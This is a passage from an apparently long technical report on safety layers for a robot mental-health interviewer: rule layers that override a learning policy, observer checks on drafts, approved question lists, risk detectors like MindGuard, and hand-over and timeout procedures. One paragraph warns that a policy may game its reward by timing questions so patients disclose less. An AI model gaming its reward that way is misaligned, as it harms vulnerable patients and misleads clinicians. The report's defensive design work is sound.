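Alshiekh and colleagues accept this outcome, because their shield always turns the unsafe action into a safe one. An interviewer's checks are less reliable. Suppose the risk check misses 5% of the answers it should catch. A policy that always proposes the probe will then ask 50 harmful questions per 1,000 such answers, while one that proposes it 2% of the time will ask one.

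The table compares the remedies, using the same rewards.

| What training uses after an override | Estimate for the probe | Estimate for the next item | What the policy proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe, with the template's reward | 0.70 | 0.60 | The probe |
| The same, minus a penalty of 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | The probe |
| The same, minus a penalty of 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | The next item |
| The template, with its own reward | Stays at 0.50 | 0.60 | The next item |
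| The template's entry and the probe's, with the 0.30 penalty | 0.40 | 0.60 | The next item |
| Masking, so the probe is never available | None needed | 0.60 | The next item |

A penalty works only if it exceeds the template's advantage over the best permitted action, which here is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. If the policy could propose the template itself, any penalty would be enough, because proposing the template would earn more than triggering it through an override. Making templates available to the policy is therefore an easy improvement.

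Storing the template with its own reward keeps the record accurate but gives the policy no information about the probe. In the example, the probe's low starting estimate happens to produce the right result. In a neural network, that estimate can rise because probes receive high rewards after milder answers and the network generalises from them.

In the drone experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Even a constant penalty improved results. Storing the executed action made training with replacement worse, particularly with PPO, which is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing the executed action only for algorithms such as TD3, which can learn from actions that another source chose.

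A penalty may work less well in the Macquarie design. If the policy receives only summary measures of the conversation, it can't learn to hold back only after disclosures. It might instead learn timing that makes people disclose less, which would also reduce the penalties. Krasowski and colleagues warn that penalties can fail because agents exploit the reward in this way. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner receives the shield's internal state as input, and an interviewer could similarly pass the risk flag to the policy.

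The Macquarie turn manager may already cause a version of the problem. If the nods it inserts improve rapport, training can attribute the improvement to whatever backchannel rate the policy set.

Whichever remedy a team uses, the rule layer has to stay on after training, because a penalty does not guarantee that the finished policy will avoid forbidden actions. A clinic can at least freeze the policy before use so that overrides with real patients do not distort it.

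### The Grounded Observer

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) brings shielding much closer to conversation. Its framework, the Grounded Observer, pairs a base model that drafts a robot's speech with an observer that checks each draft before the robot speaks. The observer enforces its rules mainly by having the base model write a new draft.

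The observer measures features of the draft and of the conversation so far, such as tone, length and how frustrated the person seems. Rules called overlays set limits on these features, and staff can change an overlay without retraining the base model. Some overlays forbid a response, while others steer the model towards a safer type of response or encourage one in certain conditions. Each overlay has a rigidity setting, which determines how far a draft may miss the limit and still pass.

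Ramnauth and colleagues give an example of an overlay for empathy. When a person's estimated frustration reaches a set level, the draft must have an empathy score e of at least 0.50, within a tolerance. The draft passes if its shortfall, δ = 0.50 − e, is no greater than that tolerance.

| Empathy score | Shortfall | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Pass, with optional feedback to the model | Reject |
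| 0.21 | 0.29 | Reject | Reject |

The two tolerance settings effectively lower the threshold to 0.45 and 0.49. They give different results only for scores between those figures, so the difference matters little unless the scoring is accurate to a few hundredths. The frustration estimate is a larger weakness, because the empathy check does not apply if the estimate is too low.

The overlay could also clash with a rule against deception. "I know exactly how you feel" would probably score well for empathy, but it is false when a robot says it. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest scoring conflicts between overlays and using them as grounds to reject a draft. They also suggest rejecting drafts when the observer's confidence in its assessment is too low.

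After a serious failure, the observer sends the base model a description of the broken rule and requests another draft. A cap limits the number of attempts. If the attempts run out, the robot can use a fallback response from a prepared library.

The cap on attempts matters for safety as well as speed, because the observer could miss a harmful draft on each new attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of drafts after a certain disclosure are harmful, and that the observer catches 95% of those and passes every good draft. With one attempt, the robot says something harmful 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of the time and uses the fallback 85.5% of the time. The chance of a harmful reply rises to about 11.6% with three independent attempts and to 31% with no cap. Feedback should improve the later drafts, so the real increase may be smaller. Even so, after a sign of acute risk the robot should use the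 fallback without trying another draft.

Ramnauth and colleagues also propose a form of planning ahead as an extension. In their example, a person says that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the base model suggests getting some rest. The draft is polite and might pass every check on its wording. A second model could simulate the person's likely replies, and if many of them led towards a crisis, the observer would have a reason to reject the draft. This applies the water-tank reasoning to a conversation, although a simulated reply is a much weaker basis for prediction than the flow through a valve.

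### Three deployments of the Grounded Observer

Ramnauth and colleagues describe three uses of the framework, in small talk, autism therapy and schools. They present these as evidence that such a system can run with real users over long periods, and do not claim that it outperforms other safeguards. The paper gives no participant numbers or outcome measures and refers readers to the team's earlier publications for results. The deployments used language models older than GPT-4o.

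Small talk is hard for language models because their training pushes them towards giving help and information. The team's overlays monitored brevity, tone, specificity and whether a reply stayed on the theme. In a comparison, a system that relied on a carefully written prompt gradually drifted back towards giving information, while the observer kept the conversation casual. Long answers seemed more awkward on a physical robot than in text, but people sometimes mistook the redrafting delay for a thoughtful pause.

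In the autism project, adults practised small talk at home for weeks with a social robot called Jibo, with no researcher present. The strictest overlays blocked abrupt changes of topic and emotionally intense language. The system also decided whether to start a session. It used a camera to count the people in view and sound to distinguish live conversation from television. If several people were present and seemed to be talking, it skipped the session.

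Ramnauth and colleagues concluded that the most important safety behaviour was often to do nothing, but background noise and blocked camera views made it harder to judge reliably when to do so. A mental-health interviewer needs a similar check on whether to proceed before its first question, since a person may not be able to answer honestly about trauma with a relative in the room.

The school project, RESET, ran for a month in a room where children from kindergarten to fifth grade went to calm down. The robot offered breathing exercises, small talk, exploration activities, drawing and storytelling. Each activity had its own observer and overlays, and a higher-level observer controlled when to start, stop or switch activities. Templates supplied the content, so the observers mainly regulated timing. They relied more on long silences, repeated refusals and fixation on one topic than on wording.

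RESET is the closest of the three to the Macquarie interviewer, and its findings conflict with the Macquarie reward. Upset children often needed the robot to use shorter utterances, ask fewer questions or stay silent, and sometimes it had to interrupt a child who was stuck on a distressing subject. The Macquarie reward favours complete questionnaires and penalises interruptions. If distressed adults have similar needs, the rule layer will have to override the policy most often when the person is most upset, which is also when its estimates of the person's state are likely to be least reliable.

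## Choosing which questions the agent may ask

A whitelist keeps the agent from asking unlisted questions even when the system has badly misread the person. But a listed question can still hurt the person if it follows certain answers, so each entry also needs conditions on when the agent may ask it. Cenacchi and colleagues publish no whitelist, so a team building a similar interviewer has to write its own.

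### Writing the list

The designer should start with the mandatory items and copy them from the official questionnaires, together with the instructions and answer options. The items that Cenacchi and colleagues print have no time frame, and "Poor appetite or overeating" is not a question without the opening line. *AgentMental*, by Hu, Wang and colleagues, includes that line, which asks how often the problem has bothered the person over the last two weeks. The robot should speak the complete stored question word for word, without passing it through a language model, which would sooner or later rephrase it.

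The next step is to attach probes to each item. Two or three are usually enough, because most unclear answers lack one particular fact. Hu and colleagues give the example of a patient who says only "I do have insomnia", which leaves out how often it happens. Their system asks about severity, frequency, duration and impact. The PHQ-8 scores only frequency, so it doesn't use answers about impact, and a clinician should decide whether that probe is worth asking.

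The next step is to write down when the agent may use each probe. "If the answer is unclear" is too loose for software. A precondition has to refer to information the system holds, such as the last item asked, its score, earlier scores and the number of probes so far. Timing needs care in the Macquarie design, where probes target whichever item or cluster of items is most uncertain. One PCL-C cluster has seven items, ranging from avoiding the memory to feeling that one's future will be cut short. The system could therefore return to the memory several questions after the person had moved on from it. A precondition that allows a probe only on the turn directly after its own item prevents this.

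Developers can suggest probes, but only a clinician who conducts mental-health interviews should approve each probe and its precondition. The whitelist entry should record the clinician's name and the date. Clinicians will disagree about how many probes to include. In *Toward Flexible Psychiatric History-Taking and Visualization*, Jung, Vo and colleagues showed 19 South Korean clinicians an AI interviewer built at the university KAIST. Ten valued broad coverage of symptoms, while nine wanted more depth. Jung and colleagues suggest letting clinicians specify questions to include or avoid, and separating changes for one disorder from changes for everyone. A whitelist needs the same separation, because otherwise one psychiatrist's exception will apply to the whole clinic.

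Finally, the team should decide what the agent does when no question on the list fits. A safe default is to acknowledge the unclear answer neutrally, leave it unscored, pass it to the clinician in the patient's own words, and move on to the next mandatory item. The interview loses a detail, but an improvised question could do more harm. If there is a sign of risk, the agent uses a de-escalation template instead. The team should count the cases where nothing fits and write a new probe if the same kind of answer repeatedly has no suitable one.

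### An entry for one trauma item

The seventh PCL-C item asks about avoiding activities or situations that recall a stressful experience. The entry has to forbid the natural follow-up, "What kind of situations?" If someone names the car park they avoid, one more question could lead them to describe what happened there. A clinician can learn whether the avoidance disrupts the person's life without knowing the place.

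The entry below is an invented example.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Mandatory item | PCL-C item 7, in the official wording, with its five answer options |
| Precondition | Item 7 was the last question; items 4, 5 and 6 all have scores of 3 or lower; the agent has used fewer than two probes on the first eight items; there is no risk flag |
| Probe A, if the answer has no clear score | "Which of the five answers fits best?" |
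| Probe B, if the score is 2 or 3 | "Does this get in the way of things you need to do? Yes or no is enough." |
| Forbidden details | What happened, where, when and who was there; which places, people or activities the person avoids |
| If the person volunteers such details | Thank them in a fixed sentence and ask nothing about the details |
| Exit | Go to item 8 after one probe, a refusal or "I don't know"; use a de-escalation template after a sign of distress |
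| Approval | Clinician's name, date, language version |

The precondition requires an actual score for each of items 4, 5 and 6 (upset, physical reactions and avoiding the subject). If the software treated a missing score as a low one, it would allow probes for people who had answered vaguely because they couldn't bear the subject. The agent does not probe a score of 4 or 5 on item 7, since that answer is already clear.

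The clinicians in the KAIST study disagreed about such questions. Some considered open discussion of trauma and suicidal thoughts essential to diagnosis and safe enough in a hospital. Others warned that questions about assault or abuse could set off reactions an AI could not handle. As a compromise, Jung and colleagues propose that the system confirm only that the problem exists and leave the details to a clinician. They also propose telling patients they may answer briefly. The entry follows both suggestions. It restricts only the robot's questions, because one clinician expected some patients to tell a machine what they would hide from a doctor.

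### How much of the wording to fix

A team can approve exact sentences, or it can approve types of question and let a language model write the sentences. It can also let the model write any question and have each one checked before the robot asks it.

| Level of control | What the software can guarantee | What the interview loses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved wording | The robot says only sentences on the list | Any reference to what the person has just said |
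| Approved types, generated wording | The system requests only approved topics, in an approved order | Fixed wording, and the chance to read every question beforehand |
| Free wording, checked afterwards | A check ran on every question | A known limit on what the robot might ask |

With 25 mandatory items and three probes for each, there are 100 sentences to approve. A clinician can read them all, and the software can enforce the list by comparing text or, as with masking, by giving the agent no other options. But fixed wording can sound stiff. For example, a patient explains that she has slept badly since her brother died, and the robot asks, "How many nights a week does this happen?" Templates with a gap, such as "You mentioned ___", help a little. The system should fill the gap from a short list of words like "sleep" or "work", because copying the patient's own words could repeat the most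 painful ones back to her.

When a language model words the questions, the rule layer guarantees only what the model is told to ask. A model told to ask about sleep will almost always do so, but it might ask "Do you have nightmares about the accident?", which also brings up the accident.

If the agent can word its questions freely, some harmful ones will get past the check. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in 1,000 generated questions is harmful and passes the check. A clinic that runs 200 interviews with ten generated questions each should then expect two harmful questions.

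For an interview built on the PHQ-8 and PCL-C, approved wording is the right choice for the mandatory items and every probe about trauma. Generated wording could be acceptable for sleep, appetite and energy once clinicians have read a large sample of the model's output. Free wording adds little here because the scores come from fixed items.

### Keeping the protocol outside the language model

The simplest way to control a language model is to put the rules in its prompt. Devilee, Yu and colleagues explain in *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity* that this control is weak because a language model picks likely next words given the conversation so far. An instruction makes some words more likely but does not bind the model, and its influence can fade as the conversation grows. They propose an external orchestration layer, software outside the model that tracks the stage of the conversation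 and limits what the model may do there.

Their example is COMET, a seven-phase therapy for negative beliefs about oneself. In the first phase, the model may draw out and summarise those beliefs but may not challenge them. In the fifth, it may introduce situations that trigger insecurity only if the person has met set criteria. The layer's four levels specify the system's overall role, the actions permitted in each phase, the conditions for moving to the next phase, and the log. An interview could use the same scheme by tying each probe to a phase as well as to an item.

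Devilee and colleagues did not build or test the layer. They accept that it adds complexity, that rigid rules can exclude a better reply, and that following a protocol doesn't prove a therapy works. Still, their main argument, that rules that must never fail belong in ordinary software, also holds for interviews.

*From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns the SCID-5-RV, a standard interview guide for diagnosing mental disorders, into a control structure called a hierarchical diagnostic state machine. It has more than 130 states, most of them tied to a question, and each answer determines the next state. Depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) each have their own part of the state machine.

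On each turn, a controlling program picks the topic and a language model playing the doctor writes the question. Another language model answers as the patient, and the program classifies the symptom as present or absent. In one group of depression questions, the path the program takes next depends on whether it has classified at least five symptoms as present. A reader can trace why the system asked about any topic, but not why it chose those words. Wan and colleagues used the system to produce PsyCoTalk, a set of 3,000 Chinese dialogues about patients with more than one disorder.

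The KAIST interviewer has a looser structure. After each question, it evaluates whether the answer is relevant, clear, informative and detailed enough, and asks up to two follow-ups if it is not. It then stops if 30 minutes have passed or it has enough information. Otherwise, it plans the next question from a store of diagnostic criteria, prioritizing the most important missing information.

The clinician then sees a dashboard with the transcript on one side and a summary on the other. Clicking a symptom in the summary highlights the patient's words that support it, and a separate list shows what the interviewer did not cover. That list is worth copying for an interview limited to whitelisted questions, because the agent could then skip a painful probe and the clinician would still see what was missed.

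### Questions learned by reinforcement

In MIND, the psychiatric system from Li and colleagues, a language model learns through reinforcement learning which questions to ask and writes them itself. On each turn, it summarises the conversation and retrieves notes from similar cases on what still needs clarifying. It then reasons about what to clarify and asks its question.

The training rewards show what such a system is trained to do in a conversation. A correct final diagnosis has a weight of 5, and newly revealed clinical information has a weight of 0.005 on each turn. A second model also scores empathy, but none of the listed rewards is for leaving a painful subject alone.

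MIND uses prepared questions as a fallback rather than a whitelist. The model first writes its own question. If that question is repetitive, badly formatted or irrelevant, the model tries again under stricter constraints. If that fails, the system asks a reference question from the most similar stored case. MIND caps the number of these fallbacks in each interview. The checks are for wasted turns, so they would not catch a harmful question that brings out new symptoms.

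Removing the fallback lowered MIND's diagnostic accuracy by about two percentage points, from 71.5% to 69.6% with one patient simulator and from 62.5% to 60.7% with another. This mildly supports whitelists, since prepared questions seem to have helped the diagnosis when free-form ones went wrong. It doesn't show how well MIND would diagnose with prepared questions alone.

### Simulated patients and human judges

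No patient took part in the tests of these three systems. People came in only to judge dialogues between machines.

| System | Results with simulated patients | Judgements by people |
|---|---|---|
| State machine (Wan and colleagues) | Every diagnosis correct in 31% of cases, against 22% for the same language model without the structure | Five psychiatrists rated 50 dialogues |
| KAIST interviewer (Jung and colleagues) | 1,440 interviews; with plain-spoken patients, 98% of essential information collected for post-traumatic stress, 86% for depression with post-traumatic stress and 78% for depression with ADHD | 19 clinicians read five interviews each and gave average ratings of 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 |
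| MIND (Li and colleagues) | Correct category in 71.5% and 62.5% of cases | Four medically trained graduate students judged 80 cases and preferred MIND in 82% of comparisons |

The percentages are not comparable because MIND chose one of four categories, while the state machine had to identify every disorder a patient had. Li and colleagues also tested a system that follows a tree of diagnostic checkpoints, and it reached 46.5%, compared with 71.5% for MIND. This gap may be due to MIND's extra training for the task, which the tree-based system did not have, rather than to free questioning.

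Simulated patients are also too cooperative to be a good test of question choice. Wan and colleagues' simulated patients at first tended to confirm every symptom, including ones missing from their records, until the team added a rule that made them say no. The team also kept only the 3,000 of about 5,000 dialogues that ended in one of six planned combinations of disorders, so the psychiatrists rated a selected sample. Jung and colleagues expect their completeness figures to be an upper limit for real patients.

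None of these results measures whether a question hurt anyone, and none compares the three levels of wording directly. The argument for approved wording on trauma therefore depends on what software can enforce. The state machine's 31% is evidence only that structure can help with diagnosis.

### Where an approved list fails

An approved question can come at the wrong moment. Hu and colleagues illustrate their system with a person who has been feeling bad about themselves. When asked how often, the person says that it happens occasionally and sometimes makes life seem to lack meaning. The system scores the topic 1 out of 3 and moves on to sleep. A question about sleep is suitable for the PHQ-8, and a precondition based on the score would allow it, so only a check on the person's words could block it.

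A wrong guess about the diagnosis causes a less obvious version of this problem. When simulated patients with ADHD told the KAIST interviewer about missed deadlines, guilt and loneliness, it began asking about depression instead. Clinicians can catch some of these errors by approving each probe together with sample answers that might come before it. With 75 probes and five answers each, they would have 375 pairs to review, which is tedious but feasible.

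Paraphrasing can also change what a validated item measures. Wan and colleagues put "in the past two weeks" only in the first question of each group and use looser words such as "recently" afterwards, to avoid sounding repetitive. They also reduced the interview guide's four-point symptom scale to present or absent, because their language models rated the four levels inconsistently, and moved some information about duration and severity to other questions. These choices are reasonable for generating dialogues, but they would make a PHQ-8 score invalid. Someone who has all eight problems on several days and someone who has them nearly every day would both answer yes to all eight questions, but the first scores 8 on the PHQ-8, below the cut-off of 10, and the second scores 24.

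Hu and colleagues also replace "how often" with "have you felt", then ask follow-up questions to get the frequency. In their example this takes three questions, including one about whether the person has sought help, while the original wording requires only one. A team that paraphrases the items should not apply the published cut-offs to the resulting scores.

The list may also be too narrow for the people it serves. The Macquarie team's recordings are in English and come from a limited range of people. PsyCoTalk and MIND use Chinese data, and the KAIST team's simulated patients were all between 19 and 33. Translating the whitelist paraphrases every sentence on it, so the mandatory items need a validated translation, and a clinician who works in that language has to approve the probes again.

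Even a good translation can miss how people talk about distress. If someone describes grief as a weight on the chest and the list has no probe for that, the robot moves to the next item by default, and the person may feel that it ignored the most important thing they said. Hu and colleagues use basic facts about a person to drop unsuitable questions, such as asking a school pupil about stress at work. This narrows the list further, so the team also has to add questions, preferably with former patients from the same community. Comparing how often no question on the list fits an answer in each language will show the team where to start. If this happens after 4% of answers in English and 15% in Korean, the Korean list needs work before the robot interviews anyone else in Korean.

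## Detecting acute risk and handing over to a person

A whitelist restricts only what the robot says, so it does not screen the patient's answers. None of the 25 mandatory items asks about suicide, so a patient may first mention it while answering a question about sleep. Cenacchi and colleagues have not yet built filters to detect such disclosures.

A team could replace the PHQ-8 with the PHQ-9, which also asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. That question would be a 26th mandatory item in a 25-turn interview. The system would still need a detector, because a patient can answer "not at all" and reveal such thoughts later.

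### From the disclosure to the hand-over

When a patient says something that may signal acute risk, the system should go through six steps:

1. The detector checks the answer before any component reacts to it.
2. The rule layer cancels the planned probe.
3. The robot speaks a de-escalation template.
4. The robot asks one safety question in wording that clinicians have approved.
5. The system alerts a named person and passes on the patient's exact words.
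6. The robot keeps contact with the patient until that person takes over.

A false alarm at step 2 only loses the interview a follow-up question, but one at step 5 takes a clinician away from another patient unnecessarily. The system can therefore cancel probes on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before it calls a clinician.

The mental-health company SonderMind (2026) uses similar tiers for chatbots. The lowest is for messages with no issue. After a disclosure without an active crisis, the chatbot shows sources of help and continues. In a high-risk situation, a fixed response replaces the chatbot's own. In an interview, the robot could follow a vague remark with the safety question, and an alert would go out only if the answer is worrying or unclear. After an explicit statement, the alert should go out immediately, while the robot is still speaking the template. A "no" to the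 safety question should not cancel that alert, since the patient may not want to tell a robot.

### MindGuard

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes two small language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, that classify each message a person sends in a mental-health chat, using the earlier conversation as context. All the researchers work at Sword Health, which sells health services, and one also has academic affiliations.

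The taxonomy has three categories: safe, self-harm and harm to others. The safe category is deliberately wide and includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work", which general-purpose filters often flag. Self-harm covers direct and indirect suicidal thoughts, questions about methods, and past attempts linked to present thoughts. Harm to others covers threats against identifiable people and the user's own abuse or neglect of a dependant.

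This taxonomy leaves two gaps in a trauma interview. In the training data, the safe category includes passive thoughts of suicide if the person also has strong reasons for living. A therapist can keep talking about such thoughts, but a robot with a fixed questionnaire can't, so it should stop probing. The labelling instructions also cover only what users plan to do, not what others do to them. A patient who says that her partner hits her could therefore count as safe, although questions about trauma may well prompt such a disclosure.

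For the test data, ten licensed psychologists played patients in chats with a language model acting as clinician. Three other psychologists labelled every message. The 67 conversations contained 1,134 patient turns, of which 20 showed a risk of self-harm and 22 a risk of harm to others. For the synthetic training data, language models wrote both sides of the conversations, and the model that played the patients also labelled their 5,812 turns.

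The table gives the number of turns that each model flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are general-purpose filters from Meta and OpenAI.

| Model | Self-harm turns caught, of 20 | Harm-to-others turns caught, of 22 | Safe turns flagged, of 1,092 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| MindGuard 4B | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| MindGuard 8B | 15 | 22 | 32 |

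The larger MindGuard model caught every threat to others but missed 5 of the 20 self-harm turns. On self-harm, the main concern in a depression interview, it did no better than OpenAI's filter and raised almost twice as many false alarms. With so few cases, its true miss rate for self-harm could plausibly be between 11% and 47%.

Farinhas and colleagues also compared the models at equal sensitivity, which is a fairer test. With thresholds set to catch 90% of all unsafe turns, the larger MindGuard model flagged 3.1% of safe turns, compared with 6.6% for Llama Guard and 8.4% for OpenAI's filter. At 95%, the figures were 5.4%, 8.8% and 13.3%. MindGuard did best at both levels, but the results combine self-harm with harm to others, so we can't tell from them which model is best for self-harm alone.

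In another test, simulated patients gradually moved towards a crisis. One chatbot carried on as usual in 25.1% of these conversations without a filter, and in 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard model as a filter. The language model that judged these outcomes had also labelled MindGuard's training data, so the judge and MindGuard may make the same mistakes.

Web searches found no independent test of MindGuard. Bentley and co-authors write that the field also has no validated, automated benchmark for the safety of mental-health chatbots, including for users at risk of suicide. A clinic that wants to use MindGuard should therefore first test it on answers from the kind of interview it conducts.

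### Other ways to detect risk

Sword Health has since added a second check to a classifier of this kind, described in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026). A reasoning model reviews each flagged message and tries to filter out exaggeration, metaphor and accounts of the past. If it confirms the risk, the chatbot receives instructions for its reply. In simulated conversations labelled by five psychologists, the system had a sensitivity of 0.92 (the share of risky conversations it caught) and a specificity of 0.85 (the share of safe conversations it classed as safe).

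A safety filter can perform much better on its developer's own data than on outside data. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from Verily, the company where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages that Verily had generated, sensitivity was 0.990 and specificity 0.992. On messages from an outside dataset, sensitivity was similar at 0.982, but specificity fell to 0.859. The risk was explicit in about 91% of the crisis messages in Verily's set, which probably made them easier to catch. The filter has separate categories for abuse and neglect, so in that respect it would suit a trauma interview better than MindGuard's taxonomy.

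Less explicit risk is harder to detect. *MHDash* (2026) compared eight language models. Several caught every severe case, but the models missed between 44% and 78% of moderate ones. Some were older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so current systems may do better. These text-based tests also don't cover speech recognition errors, which can cause a detector to miss signs of risk in a spoken interview.

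*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a monitor, EmoGuard, that reviews a chat every three turns and advises the chatbot on how to continue. In tests with simulated patients who talked to two role-playing characters, the share of patients whose PHQ-9 score rose by five points or more fell from 9.4% to zero with one character and from 4.2% to zero with the other. The size of the benefit is uncertain because an earlier experiment in the same paper gave starting rates of 29.2% and 8.3% for these characters. A review every three turns is also too slow for acute risk, because the robot could ask two more questions after a disclosure before the next review. EmoGuard could still help detect distress that builds slowly.

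### How many alerts to expect

Suppose that 2% of patients disclose acute risk and that the detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity (these rates are invented). In 1,000 interviews, the detector correctly flags 19 of the 20 patients who disclose acute risk and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. The clinician on duty therefore receives 68 alerts, of which only 28% are real.

The table applies the same 2% to the published rates.

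| Source of the rates | True alerts | False alerts | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 19 | 49 | 1 |
| Areias and colleagues | 18 | 147 | 2 |
| Nelson and colleagues, Verily's messages | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Nelson and colleagues, outside messages | 20 | 138 | 0 |

The last two rows are too favourable, because Nelson and colleagues measured error rates for single messages and an interview contains many. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of safe turns. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in a 25-turn interview is:

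1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22

So about 22% of interviews without any risk would produce an alert. Reducing this to 5% would require a detector that wrongly flags only about 0.2% of safe turns. The larger MindGuard model wrongly flagged 32 of 1,092 safe turns, about 2.9%, which would mean a false alert in 52% of interviews.

The 52% estimate is probably too high, because real errors are unlikely to be independent. A patient who often exaggerates may set off the detector five times, so the same number of false alarms would fall in fewer interviews. Short questionnaire answers may also cause fewer errors than the open conversations in MindGuard's test set. Even so, a clinic should ask a supplier for the false-alarm rate per interview, because a low rate per message can still mean false alarms in many interviews.

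False alerts become a safety problem when there are so many that staff start to answer them slowly. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will produce many false alarms in settings where crises are rare, and that people must review the alerts. A second automatic check can reduce the reviewing. In the invented example, a check that passes 95% of true alerts and rejects 80% of false ones would leave about 18 true and 10 false alerts. It would also miss roughly one more patient per 1,000 interviews, so the rule layer should still cancel the probe on the first detector's flag alone.

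### When the system is unsure

A detector often can't determine whether a remark signals risk, and the designers must decide what happens then. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, measured the downside of assuming the worst. They built a safety layer for chatbots with rules finalised by two trainee clinical psychologists. A language model answers 15 factual questions about the conversation, such as whether the person mentions lethal means, and ordinary software checks whether the chatbot's reply contains a US emergency or crisis number. Fixed rules then determine whether the reply may go out. If the language model can't determine a fact, the layer uses the more dangerous answer.

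The layer raised a crisis alarm on 39 of 81 messages that didn't need one. The same language model, when given the rules and prompted for a verdict directly, did so on 23. Both methods missed 2 of 13 real cases. On 500 borderline health prompts that most filters classify as harmless, the layer left 56 of the chatbot's replies unchanged, added a referral to 364, and blocked 80. Lyu and colleagues say the layer isn't ready for use.

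The team used its record of each decision to find the cause. An earlier version had blocked only 30 of the 500 replies. The team then revised the rules and reworded the questions put to the language model, and the rewording caused most of the increase in blocked replies. A narrower definition of acute distress made the model answer "undetermined" in 56 cases, and the layer treated all of them as crises. A clinic should therefore retest its detector after any change to the prompt, even one meant to clarify a definition.

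Lyu and colleagues calculated that the layer would block 24 of the 500 replies if it treated unknown facts as no risk. If it instead sent every conversation with an unknown fact to a person, that person would have to review 431. An interviewer can do better by asking the patient. For example, "I can't go on like this" might refer to a job or to life itself, and the approved safety question can help find out which. If the answer is still unclear, the system should call someone.

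### What the template should contain

Areias and colleagues define a proper response to risk as clear and proportionate, with questions about the risk, suitable crisis services, appropriate urgency and follow-up. Their protocols draw on established clinical tools, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which structures questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. With the safety system on, the estimated probability of a proper response rose from 28% to 88% for one language model and from 63% to 89% for another.

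Those models wrote their own replies, so the results don't show which fixed wording works best. Lyu and colleagues used placeholder messages and did not evaluate them. Clinicians therefore have to write the template from their own experience, preferably with people who have been in such a crisis. Here is an invented example for a clinic:

"Thank you for telling me. I've stopped the interview. I'm a machine, so I'm asking Dr Lee, who works here, to come and talk with you."

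After a short pause, the robot asks the safety question: "Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

The template acknowledges the disclosure without claiming to understand it and explains what will happen next. It shouldn't promise secrecy, because the system is about to share what the patient said. It also shouldn't say when Dr Lee will arrive until she has confirmed that she is coming. A different template should cover threats to others, since the safety question above would make no sense there.

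The robot also needs the right local crisis number in case the patient leaves. The list in Lyu and colleagues' system is for the United States, so it would not help a patient in Sydney. A crisis number should supplement the hand-over, because a robot that only reads one out leaves a distressed person to make the call alone.

While they wait, the robot can say a few approved sentences, such as "I'm still here" and "Dr Lee is on her way", or stay quiet if the patient prefers. It should not return to the questionnaire, even if the patient says, "Forget I said that." Under MindGuard's training labels, a later message can count as safe again, so the rule layer has to keep the risk flag on until a clinician removes it.

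### If nobody answers

The named person should have to accept the alert, because it could reach a phone in an empty office. The best protection is for the system to ask the clinician on duty, before the interview, to confirm that they are available, and to start only once they have.

If Dr Lee still does not respond, the system alerts a second named clinician, then anyone on site trained for this, and finally the emergency services if the clinic's procedure calls for them. The clinic should agree on this order in advance and rehearse it at the times interviews take place, including lunch breaks and late afternoons. The robot should also be honest about the delay: "I haven't reached Dr Lee yet, so I'm calling someone else." It must never resume the interview just because nobody has come.

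If the patient walks out before anyone arrives, the alert stays open until a clinician has tried to contact the patient and recorded the result. Anyone who arrives in time should already have the patient's words and the answer to the safety question, so the patient doesn't have to repeat everything. The robot stops speaking when the clinician takes over.

### Legal duties

The legal duties, like the template, depend on the kind of risk. Farinhas and colleagues point out that clinicians may have a duty to protect the target of a credible threat or to report the abuse of a child or dependent adult. These duties differ from those for suicide risk. The system should therefore record which kind of risk it detected, and the clinician should decide whether to make a report.

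A lawyer should check the EU and US state rules on crisis protocols and human oversight separately for each place where the robot will work. A law on companion chatbots may not cover an interviewer that a clinic uses for assessment, but rules on medical devices or professional care may. The lawyer should look at each law's definitions, its exemptions for clinical services, and whether its duties fall on the developer, the clinic or both. The lawyer should also check when each duty takes effect, because a law can be in force before all of its requirements apply.

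## Setting dwell caps, timeouts and fallbacks

An interviewer that asks only approved questions can still harm a patient through bad timing, even when the patient shows no sign of acute risk. It might cut off someone who is working up to an answer, keep returning to an assault, or go silent because a server has crashed. Time limits help with all of these problems, but a single limit isn't enough, because five seconds, already a long wait for a database, is too short for a patient describing a nightmare.

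### Four clocks

The rule layer needs separate timers for each answer, each topic, the session, and any wait for a component or person. The settings below are suggestions.

| Clock | Starts | Pauses | Resets | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | When the robot stops speaking | While the microphone is faulty or someone comes into the room | Whenever the patient speaks, then runs again once they stop | The robot says "Take your time", and later offers to skip the question or take a break |
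| Topic | With the first question on the topic | While the patient is speaking, and during breaks | Only in a new interview | The robot asks no more probes on the topic |
| Session | With the first question of the interview | During breaks | Only when a clinician approves another session | The robot lets the patient finish, closes with approved words and lists the missing items for the clinician |
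| Component or person | When the system sends a request | Never | When a valid reply arrives | The system uses a fallback or calls the next person |

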